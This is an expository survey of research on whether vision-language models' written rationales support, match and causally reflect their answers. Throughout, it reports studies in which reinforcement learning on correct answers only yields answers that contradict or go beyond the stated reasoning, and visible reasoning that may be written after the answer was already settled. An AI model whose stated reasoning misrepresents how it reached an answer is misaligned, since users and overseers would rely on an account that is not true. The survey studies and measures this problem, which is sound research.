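# Rationale-answer consistency in vision-language models and the reliability of their answers

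## What it means for a rationale to support an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. A standard test is visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about an image, such as "How many bikes are there?" Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) set out the general form of this task in *VQA*, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten human answers to each question. An answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it. There is also a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. In both versions, the score depends only on the answer, not on how the model arrived at it.

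Many VLMs also write a rationale, the text a model gives as the reasoning for its answer. The rationale can come before or after the answer. In the system that Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built in *Multimodal Explanations*, it comes after. The system predicts an answer, and then a second component uses the image, the question and that answer to write a one-sentence justification, for instance that a meal is healthy because there are vegetables on the table. The justification cannot have influenced the answer, which was already fixed.

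Recent models mostly write the rationale first, often between a pair of "think" tags, and then the answer. A language model generates each piece of text conditional on everything before it, so a rationale that comes first is available to the model when it writes the answer, though the model may not use it. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes from the image to the answer. The model can reach the answer through the rationale, or directly from its internal representations, in which case the rationale is a justification produced alongside the answer.

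### Four properties of a response

*Correctness* belongs to the answer: it matches the true answer to the question.

A response is *consistent* if its rationale, read on its own, leads to the answer given. A response whose rationale misreads the image is still consistent if the answer follows from that rationale. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) gives the rationale and the answer, but not the image, to a judge model, which is a language model used to check whether the two agree. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as inconsistent if the rationale implies a different answer or provides no substantive evidence for the answer given. The inconsistency rate is the number of inconsistent responses divided by the number of responses a judge could evaluate.

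Whether a rationale "leads to" an answer can be tested in more than one way. The judge that Cao and colleagues use extracts a conclusion from the rationale and compares it with the final answer. A rationale consisting only of "It must be four" would presumably pass, although it contains no reasons. The stricter test in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is whether the rationale is sufficient to derive the decision. Consistency figures from different papers are therefore not quite comparable.

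A rationale is *grounded* when what it says about the image is true. Uppaal and colleagues split a rationale into perception steps, which report something visible, and reasoning steps, which draw inferences from earlier statements. Only perception steps can be grounded or ungrounded. A rationale usually contains several perception steps, so groundedness is a matter of degree, and Kancheti and colleagues report it as the share of visual statements that a judge finds accurate.

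A rationale is *causally faithful* if it reflects the computation inside the model that determined the answer. Readers cannot tell whether it does from the response and the image alone, so researchers use interventions, such as altering the image or the rationale and checking whether the answer changes.

### One photograph, six responses

An invented example shows how the four differ. A photograph shows a kitchen table with three white cups in front of a teapot and a blue cup half hidden behind it. The question is how many cups are on the table, and the correct answer is four. The "grounded" column below covers perception steps only.

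| Rationale | Answer | Consistent | Grounded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three white cups stand in front of the teapot and a blue one behind it. That makes four. | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two white cups stand in front of the teapot and a red one behind it. That makes three. | 3 | yes | no | no |
| Two white cups stand in front of the teapot and a blue one behind it. That makes three. | 4 | no | no | yes |
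| Three white cups stand in front of the teapot and a blue one behind it. That makes four. | 3 | no | yes | no |
| Two white cups stand in front of the teapot and two blue ones behind it. That makes four. | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Three white cups stand in front of the teapot. That makes three. | 3 | yes | yes | no |

The response with the red cup would pass a consistency check because its arithmetic is correct and its answer follows from its rationale. Someone who cannot see the photograph could not tell that the answer is wrong. The same check would reject the response that argues for three cups and then answers "4", even though that answer is correct.

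Real models produce cases like these. Kancheti and colleagues show a model whose rationale argues for "lamp" but whose answer is "box", which is correct. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the responses of Video-R1-7B to MMVU, a set of questions about videos. Sound reasoning preceded a wrong answer in 18.4% of the responses, and flawed reasoning preceded a correct one in 2.5%. *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some correct answers came with rationales that contradicted the image, gave too little support or made no sense. This problem motivated Self-Rationale Calibration, a training method that ranks a model's own rationale-answer pairs. All of these examples come from open models with about 7 billion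 parameters, and the strongest current models may well produce fewer.

In the last row of the table, everything the rationale reports seeing is there, and the error lies in what it leaves out. But "that makes three" is arguably a claim about the photograph too, and a false one. If groundedness covered the conclusion as well as the observations, a consistent and fully grounded rationale could never lead to a wrong count, because the answer would only repeat a statement already known to be true. Separating perception steps from reasoning steps avoids building correctness into the definition this way. The judge in *Faithful GRPO* scores every sentence that makes a visual claim, so a false total would probably lower the rationale's score, and on counting questions that score must overlap with accuracy to some extent.

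The table has no column for causal faithfulness because its contents are not enough to determine it. Suppose two models both produce the first response. One used the cups it lists to reach "4". The other learned from its training data that "four" is a common answer to questions about cups, and would have answered "4" even if the photograph had shown two. Only the first model's rationale is causally faithful, even though the text, image and answer are the same for both.

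Causal faithfulness does not guarantee a correct answer either, even when the response is also consistent and grounded in what it reports. For example, a model may fail to detect the blue cup, list the three white ones and answer "3" because of that list. This response has all three properties, but it is wrong because it leaves out the blue cup.

A rationale that argues for three cups cannot fully explain why the model answered "4", so researchers generally treat consistency as a precondition for causal faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies models that control robots, likewise treats agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

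Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that these properties can vary separately in practice. They tested four small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on judging whether an image is persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home". Average groundedness was 61.5% without extra training, 67.6% after training with a reward for correct answers only, and 79.3% after training on rationales that larger models had written. Training on written rationales also produced the highest consistency, about 9 percentage points above the versions without extra training. Yet the versions without extra training scored highest on a third measure, which is whether a model becomes less confident in its answer when the image is edited to weaken the evidence its rationale cites.

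The training rationales show the gap between consistency and groundedness most clearly. The larger models had the correct label when they wrote them, and in samples from the four sets, 98.1% to 100% of the rationales were consistent with that label, but only 79.9% to 85.6% were grounded. The true gap may be smaller, because the judge model for groundedness was stricter than people. In most of its disagreements with human annotators, it rejected a rationale that they had accepted. People also found consistency far easier to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.996 for consistency and 0.680 for groundedness.

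### Why "faithful" means different things in different papers

The word "faithful" appears constantly in papers on this subject and has more than one meaning. In interpretability research, which tries to explain how models reach their outputs, it has the causal sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with a plausible explanation, which people find convincing. They regard confusing the two as dangerous, and give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need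 the explanation.

Much of the work on VLMs uses "faithful" in a weaker sense. Cao and colleagues train for consistency and describe the result as "more faithful reasoning traces". Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to mean groundedness. For Kancheti and colleagues, a faithful rationale is both consistent and grounded, and *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) similarly requires logical coherence and grounding in the visual evidence. Lee and colleagues use the word to cover all three of their measures, though they concede that these cannot establish that the model relied on its rationale.

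Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, use "faithfulness" to mean that the final answer agrees with the written reasoning. They say, more openly than most, that this differs from the stronger notion in Jacovi and Goldberg, and explain that the internal causal role of a rationale is hard to test at scale. That seems a fair reason to measure consistency but a weaker reason to keep calling it faithfulness, since a reader who sees only the headline result that a method "improves faithfulness" will naturally assume it describes what happens inside the model.

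Tests designed for the causal notion have the same problem. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) reviewed tests for text-only models that change the input or the rationale and record what happens to the output. They argue that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and that the internal processes behind an answer and its explanation could still differ. In a companion study of VLMs, *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) estimated how much the image and the text each contribute to what a model writes. The image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers, and the difference was larger when the rationale came first. A rationale can therefore describe the image in detail even when the answer depends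 rather little on it.

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer is interested in a further property, reliability, which is the probability that the answer is correct given what the user can observe about it. A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows that an explanation can help users judge whether an answer is correct without being faithful. They imagine a system that "explains" its output by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, although the highlighting never reflects how the system decided. By the same logic, consistency could be a useful sign of a correct answer without being any evidence of causal faithfulness, so the two claims need separate support.

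### How early work judged visual rationales

The first studies of written rationales for visual questions mostly avoided the problem of inconsistency because of how they set up the task. In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) gave their model the correct answer and asked it only for a justification. The model was GPT-2, a small language model, with added input from image-recognition systems. It never chose an answer, so its rationale could not conflict with its own choice. Crowdworkers rated the rationales on two criteria. Visual plausibility meant that the rationale supported the given answer in the context of the image, which combines something like consistency with something like groundedness in one judgment. Visual fidelity meant that it mentioned nothing unrelated to the image, which is close to groundedness.

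On questions about film scenes, the best version of the model scored 60.9% for plausibility, compared with 87.2% for rationales written by people. Raters accepted 70.6% of the rationales from a version of GPT-2 with no access to the images when they could not see the images either, but only 53.1% when they could. Evidently, much of what makes a rationale sound good is unrelated to the image.

A benchmark from the following year, *e-ViL* (2021), did have models answer first. Its annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer, and could separately mark an insufficient justification (such as "because it's cloudy" for "the sea is not calm") or a wrong description of the image. They rated explanations only when the answer was correct, and the benchmark's overall score rested on the simplifying assumption that any explanation of a wrong answer is false. Under that rule, the response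 with the red cup fails, and nothing records that its rationale and answer agree.

Wu and Mooney (2018) were early advocates of causal faithfulness in this field. In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, they objected that the explanations from Park and colleagues were "post hoc justification" that did not follow the system's processing. They used the network's gradients to identify which objects in the image the system's answer drew on, and trained their own explanation module only on human explanations that drew on the same objects. This excluded about 30% of the human explanations.

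### Three ways of training a model

Most of the methods for changing how rationales and answers relate use one of three kinds of training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs with target responses, raising the probability it assigns to each successive piece of the target. If the targets contain rationales, the model learns to write similar ones. The target rationales often come from a larger model. For example, Kancheti and colleagues used about 45,000 rationales from a model with 72 billion parameters to fine-tune one with 7 billion.

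Preference tuning works from pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate model to assign rewards. For an input $x$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier copy of it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the earlier copy. What the model learns depends entirely on who or what chose the preferred responses, and on what grounds.

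Answer-only reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own responses and rewards them for a correct final answer and for following the required format. In the version that Kancheti and colleagues describe, each contributes half of the reward. The common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, including their rationales. The content of the rationale doesn't affect the reward, so on the question about the kitchen table, a rationale that finds all four cups and one that argues for three receive the same reward if the answer after each is "4".

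## How often rationales and answers disagree

Published inconsistency rates for open VLMs after answer-only reinforcement learning range from about 8% to 100%. Model size and the kind of question explain part of this range. The rest comes from measurement choices, such as which judge to use and how to count a rationale that never reaches a conclusion.

### Asking a judge model

The most common method is to ask a judge model whether the rationale and the answer agree. Cao and colleagues have GPT-5 do this in steps. It first extracts the option that the rationale commits to, then copies the final answer, expanding a bare letter into the option's full text. Finally, it compares the two and outputs "yes" if they match, "no" if they differ, or "none" if the rationale commits to no option. The prompt omits the correct answer because a judge given that answer might read it into the rationale.

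In one example, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The model's rationale is that the cone looks smaller, so it is farther away and the trailer is closer. The model then answers "traffic cone", which is correct. A judge comparing the two would extract "trailer" from the rationale and "traffic cone" from the answer, and output "no" because they don't match.

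Judged consistency is the share of responses that the judge accepts. Huang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{judged consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[J(t_d, a_d) = \text{consistent}\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of test questions, $t_d$ and $a_d$ are the model's rationale and answer for question $d$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

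They applied this measure to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on written rationales and again after answer-only reinforcement learning with GRPO. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of video questions. About 15% of responses on MathVista and 18% on MMVU were already inconsistent before reinforcement learning.

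Human experts also checked 50 responses per model from each benchmark and found a fall from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU. The direction is the same, but the differences amount to three responses and two, which is too few to confirm a change of this size.

*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a judge answer each question from the rationale alone, and uses the judge's accuracy to measure how much of the necessary information the rationales contain. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the judge was slightly less accurate than the VLM for the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so some of their rationales probably left out steps that the answer needed. Similar accuracies do not establish that the judge and the VLM agreed on individual questions, because each could be right where the other was wrong.

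### Shuffling the answer options

Huang and colleagues also devised a test for multiple-choice questions that needs no judge:

1. The model receives the image or video and the question with its options, and writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The researchers put the options in a different order.
3. They give the model the same image or video and the reordered question, together with the rationale from step 1.
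4. The model writes only a new answer, and the researchers check whether it matches the old one.

Shuffle consistency is the share of questions on which the two answers match:

$$\text{shuffle consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[M(x_d, q_d, t_d) = M(x_d, S(q_d), t_d)\right]$$

$M$ is the model, $x_d$ is the image or video, $q_d$ is the question with its options, $t_d$ is the rationale and $S$ is the shuffle. The table shows the results for both measures on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VideoMME and TempCompass are also sets of video questions.

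| Training stage | Judged, MathVista | Judged, MMVU | Shuffle, MMVU | Shuffle, VideoMME | Shuffle, TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| After GRPO | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% | 25.6% | 10.4% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the very low figures to how the rationales end. The rationales used for fine-tuning often close with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and the model learns to do the same. Suppose the question about the kitchen table has the options (A) 2, (B) 3, (C) 4 and (D) 5, and the rationale counts four cups and ends with "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, (A) is 4 and (C) is 2. A model that relies on the count now answers (A) and passes, but one that copies the letter answers (C) and fails, even though its original rationale supported its original answer.

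Copying the letter explains the low score only if the test compares the content of the chosen options. If it compared letters, a model that always copied "(C)" would score 100%. Even then, copying may not be the whole explanation. With four options and a random shuffle, (C) would keep its content a quarter of the time, so a model that always copied the letter would score about 25%. A score of 5.9% suggests that the shuffle rarely left the chosen option in place, or that something else also went wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to supervised fine-tuning, but they give no shuffle score from before fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how far the score fell.

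A high score is also difficult to interpret. A model that answers from the image without using its rationale will choose the same option before and after the shuffle. If its rationale supports an answer of three cups but it answers "4" both times, it passes the shuffle test, even though a judge would correctly reject the response.

The two measures therefore capture different things. On MMVU, the same fine-tuned model scores 82.3% on one and 31.4% on the other, and GRPO lowers the judged figure while raising the shuffle figure. Judged consistency comes closer to measuring whether a rationale supports its answer. The shuffle test detects dependence on option letters, a real but narrower weakness. Huang and colleagues also use the shuffle to generate rewards in a training method called ACRE.

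### How reliable the judges are

Zhao and colleagues tested their judges more thoroughly by having three open language models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judge the same responses from open VLMs. On five sets of spatial questions, all three agreed on 89.2% to 94.2% of responses. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 on these sets and from 0.80 to 0.84 on three more general benchmarks.

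Judge models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with people. They took 600 responses from two open models, and three people judged each response independently. The three were unanimous on 554 of them. This is how the majority verdict compared with that of Qwen3-32B:

| | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| People: consistent | 384 | 41 |
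| People: inconsistent | 8 | 167 |

People found 29.2% of the 600 responses inconsistent, and the judge flagged 34.7%. The judge agreed with the human majority on 91.8% of the responses, and most of the disagreements were over responses that only the judge considered inconsistent. Neither inconsistency rate describes ordinary use, because 400 of the responses followed prompts containing misleading text.

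The false alarms matter most when inconsistency is rare. Qwen3-32B rejected 41 of the 425 responses that people considered consistent, or nearly 10%. If that error rate held everywhere, the judge would flag almost one response in ten from a model whose rationales and answers always agreed, so a measured inconsistency rate below 10% could be mostly judging errors.

Stronger judges may do better. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 reached 99.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) against a human majority vote. But their task was probably easier, because the decision was always "persuasive" or "unpersuasive" and the larger models wrote the rationales to fit a known label.

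Judges have much more trouble checking what a rationale reports about the image than judging consistency. In the same study, GPT-5's agreement with people on groundedness was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.145. Lee and colleagues then refined the instructions, added five worked examples and switched to a newer model, GPT-6-astra, which together raised kappa to 0.418 and balanced accuracy to 80.1%.

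Even an accurate consistency judge misses errors about the image, which it never sees, and some faults in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues prompt the judge to consider only the rationale's final judgment, because a model may revise its answer while reasoning. This avoids penalizing a model for correcting a mistake. But the judge would also accept a response whose rationale argues for one option until the last sentence, then switches to another without giving a reason.

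*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) describes a model that watches a golf video and has to choose the next action. Its rationale suggests moving the ball to the tee, but its answer is "hit ball with club". Under the final-judgment rule, the response would probably have counted as consistent if the rationale had ended with one more sentence, such as "so the next step is to hit the ball".

### Rationales that reach no conclusion

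Some rationales only describe the image or list the options. They neither contradict the answer nor lead to it, and researchers differ in how they treat them. Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent if the judge outputs "none". Zhao and colleagues tell their judge to accept a response with no rationale and to reject one whose answer is missing or cut off.

The inconsistency rate can depend heavily on how researchers count rationales that reach no conclusion. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 60 have a rationale that matches the answer, 10 have one that contradicts it, and 30 have one that reaches no conclusion. The inconsistency rate is 40% if the 30 count as inconsistent, 10% if they count as consistent, and about 14% if researchers exclude them.

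Cao and colleagues report the following inconsistency rates for four open models after answer-only GRPO. CVBench tests counting and spatial relations, MathVision and MathVista contain math problems, and the last two benchmarks contain visual puzzles.

| Model | CVBench | MathVision | MathVista | PuzzleVQA | AlgoPuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8% | 47.0% | 74.9% | 100% | 96.6% |
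| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4% | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 30.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Qwen2-VL-2B has an inconsistency rate of 100% on PuzzleVQA, but it is very unlikely that every rationale contradicted its answer. Cao and colleagues warn in one of their judge prompts that rationales for these puzzles are often short and may not name any of the options, and they note that small models can write incomplete or empty reasoning. Their prompt for benchmark results requires an explicit commitment to one of the listed options, so a rationale that only implies its conclusion can count as inconsistent. They do not report how many responses lacked a conclusion and how many contradicted the answer. If all of them lacked one, no responses would count as inconsistent under a rule that ignored missing conclusions. The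 model still answered 51.1% of the puzzles correctly.

The choice of denominator also matters. Cao and colleagues exclude responses that the judge could not evaluate, which gives the 15.8% in the table for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision. But when they sort the model's responses by consistency and correctness, the two inconsistent groups add up to 60.7%. On PuzzleVQA, the corresponding figures are 16.3% and 16.5%. Cao and colleagues do not explain the gap on MathVision. The second calculation may count responses as inconsistent when the judge could not evaluate them, in which case they made up more than half of the model's MathVision responses.

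Comparisons between papers are even less certain. Cao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an inconsistency rate of 9.9% on MathVista after answer-only GRPO, while Huang and colleagues report 18.7%. The two groups used different training data and different judges, and Huang and colleagues tested only the multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues report 42.1% for the same base model after similar training, on questions about what a person in a video should do next. The pattern is clearer within Cao and colleagues' results, which all come from the same procedure. Inconsistency is lowest on CVBench for almost every model, and the 2-billion-parameter model has the highest rate on every benchmark.

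### Open and closed models on ordinary questions

Zhao and colleagues provide the main comparison between open and closed models. The open models were SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial, five reasoning models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The closed models were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All nine answered questions from five spatial benchmarks, and Qwen3-32B judged the responses.

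On unaltered questions, the closed models' answers agreed with their rationales much more often than the open models' answers did. Zhao and colleagues chart the shares without giving percentages, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. Among the open models, those that best resisted misleading text in the prompt were also the most inconsistent, even on questions without such text.

Zhao and colleagues take the gap as evidence that current reinforcement learning for open models is deficient. That is plausible, but the closed models also differ in size, training data and many other respects, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. The gap does suggest that inconsistency rates measured on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters may not apply to the strongest systems.

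The closed and open models' rationales are also not quite equivalent. Zhao and colleagues obtained the closed models' rationales by asking for an "internal monologue" between "think" tags. Models such as o3 also reason in hidden text before they write a visible response. The visible rationale may therefore be a summary written after the model has settled on an answer, which would make it almost automatically consistent with that answer. The open models, by contrast, mostly wrote in a format they had learned in training, and the text between the tags was their only written reasoning.

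No comparable measurements seem to exist for newer frontier models, though two studies from autumn 2026 measure something related. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models for "process-answer consistency", meaning that a model's decision fits the evidence it has listed. For example, a model that lists two objects a question could refer to is inconsistent if it then picks one instead of mentioning both or asking for clarification.

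Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *SpatialChain*, but their judge tests groundedness by comparing each rationale with a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in an image and the relations between them. They also found that the two models' rationales were only about a quarter and a third as long as the reference texts. A consistency test that counted missing conclusions as failures could give such brief rationales a high inconsistency rate even if none contradicted its answer.

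## Why training on correct answers separates rationale from answer

In most published training runs, answer-only reinforcement learning makes a VLM more accurate and its rationales less consistent with its answers. The usual explanation begins with how GRPO assigns credit within a response. If response $i$ in a group earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

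where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As Chen and colleagues spell out, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response then receives this same advantage. Apart from scaling, each token's contribution to the first update is

$$A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

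where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of response $i$, $o_{i,<t}$ is the text before it, and $x$ is the image and question. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### A group of four responses

Suppose the question about the kitchen table has the options (A) 2, (B) 3, (C) 4 and (D) 5, and GRPO samples these four responses:

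| Response | End of rationale | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That makes four." | (C) | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "That makes three." | (C) | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | "That makes four." | (B) | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | "That makes three." | (B) | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1 (ignoring $\epsilon$). A format reward would not change these advantages. If a correct answer and correct format each earned half a point, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

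GRPO reinforces every token of response 2, including the miscount and the "(C)" that contradicts it, and suppresses every token of response 3, including the correct count. Huang and colleagues argue that both cases make rationales and answers less consistent. They say that punishing sound reasoning favors shorter, more hedged rationales, while rewarding lucky answers reinforces shortcuts such as a preference for certain option letters. But only the update from response 2 directly trains the model to contradict its rationale. The update from response 3 makes the correct count less likely, but it also makes "(B)" less likely after a count of four, which helps consistency.

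The model learns very little about counting from the four responses. Each count appears once with an advantage of +1 and once with −1, so if the wording is otherwise identical, the effects on the rationale cancel out. The answer "(C)" becomes more likely after either count.

Real groups are rarely this balanced. When answers mostly follow from rationales, sound rationales receive more reward. Suppose that in a group of eight, three of the four sound rationales precede a correct answer, but only one of the four flawed ones does. The average advantage is then +0.5 for the sound rationales and −0.5 for the flawed ones. Answer-only training can therefore improve rationales only to the extent that the answers depend on them.

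Now suppose the model has learned to answer "(C)" regardless of its rationale, and three in ten of its rationales still end in "three". Its accuracy on this question is 100% and its inconsistency rate is 30%. Every response in a group gets the same reward, so all advantages are zero and training on this question no longer helps correct the rationales.

Two studies of text-only models show that rewarding answers can change parts of a response that are not scored. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format. The model became more accurate but also increasingly repeated and rechecked answers it had already reached, because the reward for a correct response also reinforces its unnecessary text. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that a single GRPO step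 on Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers only, moved the model's internal activations toward its "thinking" mode. Correct responses happened to resemble that mode more than wrong ones did.

### How inconsistency grows during training

Kancheti and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how consistency changes during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on written rationales, then trained it with answer-only GRPO for 1,000 steps and tested it on seven sets of spatial questions. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the inconsistency rate rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The final inconsistency rate was 57.1% on MindCube, which requires combining several views of a scene.

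*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found a similar pattern without the initial fine-tuning. The table compares its main run with those of Kancheti et al. and Huang et al. All the runs use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each arrow points from the value before GRPO to the value after it.

| Study | Benchmarks | Accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kancheti and colleagues | Seven spatial sets | 57.7% → 65.1% | 7.4% → 26.1% |
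| Jia and colleagues | Five sets, mostly mathematics | 49.1% → 53.6% | 5% → 19% |
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista | 68.0% → 70.4% | 14.8% → 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | MMVU | 61.3% → 60.8% | 17.7% → 20.3% |

Huang and colleagues found a much smaller increase after training on about 9,200 questions, compared with about 49,000 for Kancheti and colleagues. But the amount of training data cannot fully explain such differences. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same model on the same image data and ended with an inconsistency rate of 8.2%, less than half that of their main run. They do not explain the difference.

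Jia and colleagues also tracked the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. It rose from about 47% to a peak of 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. At the peak, about 2% of responses were correct but inconsistent, so accuracy must already have been around 53%. The remaining steps added very little accuracy, while the inconsistency rate roughly tripled. The entire net gain in correct answers over the original model consisted of answers that their rationales did not support.

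The rationale and answer can separate even when a question has no answer options. In the same run, the inconsistency rate rose from 5.9% to 20.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 1.8% to 14.7% on open-ended ones. On multiple-choice questions, the model typically reached one option in its rationale and then chose the letter of another. On open-ended questions, it often derived one result and then gave a different number without deriving it.

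The largest body of evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who collected about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training their four Qwen models (2 to 7 billion parameters). Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often grew. Some of the growth could come from rationales becoming vaguer rather than contradicting the answer more often, because their judge also flags rationales that reach no conclusion.

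The problem may be milder in larger models. Jia and colleagues found fewer correct but inconsistent responses from a 7-billion-parameter model than from a 3-billion-parameter one, although the share rose during training in both. Results from two small models are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

### When the two disagree, which is right?

Cao and colleagues report that in inconsistent responses, the final answer is correct more often than the rationale's conclusion. Huang and colleagues' results for Video-R1-7B on MMVU suggest the opposite, since 18.4% of responses had sound reasoning but a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had unsound reasoning but a correct answer.

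The contrast is sharpest with PuzzleVQA. After answer-only GRPO, the rationale contradicted a correct answer in 12.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses and a wrong answer in 3.6%. If each puzzle has one solution, a rationale that contradicts a correct answer must be wrong, so among the inconsistent responses, the rationale can have been right only in the 3.6% with a wrong answer. Jia and colleagues' main run falls in between, with a correct answer in about a third of the inconsistent responses. In the other two thirds, the rationale may have been right, or both the rationale and the answer may have been wrong.

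Part of the conflict probably comes from how researchers count rationales that reach no conclusion. Such rationales cannot be right, so if Cao and colleagues included them, their comparison favored the answer. This could matter most for the short rationales on visual puzzles.

The figure of 18.4% also looks too high. Video-R1-7B answered 62.9% of the MMVU questions correctly. If its answers had always followed its rationales, it would have gained 18.4 points and lost 2.5, for an accuracy of about 79%. That would put a 7-billion-parameter model above GPT-4o, which Chen and colleagues list at 75.4%. It seems more likely that some of the reasoning Huang and colleagues count as sound did not lead to the correct option. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge consistency, and if that model also sorted these responses from their text alone, it could not have detected rationales that misdescribed the video.

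The models themselves may still differ. Video-R1-7B was trained on many example rationales before reinforcement learning, and it was answering multiple-choice questions about videos. A model with this training could plausibly describe the right option and then give the wrong letter. Cao and colleagues applied GRPO directly to the released Qwen models, without first training them on example rationales, and many of their questions were about simple images. In that setting, a model could more easily get the answer from the image while writing a poor rationale. Separating these explanations would require running both judging procedures on the same responses.

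The conflict affects the explanation for why inconsistency grows. If inconsistent responses usually have correct answers, GRPO mostly reinforces them. By Huang and colleagues' figures, it would instead punish about seven inconsistent responses for every one it rewards, which should teach the model not to contradict its rationales. Yet they also found that GRPO slightly increased inconsistency.

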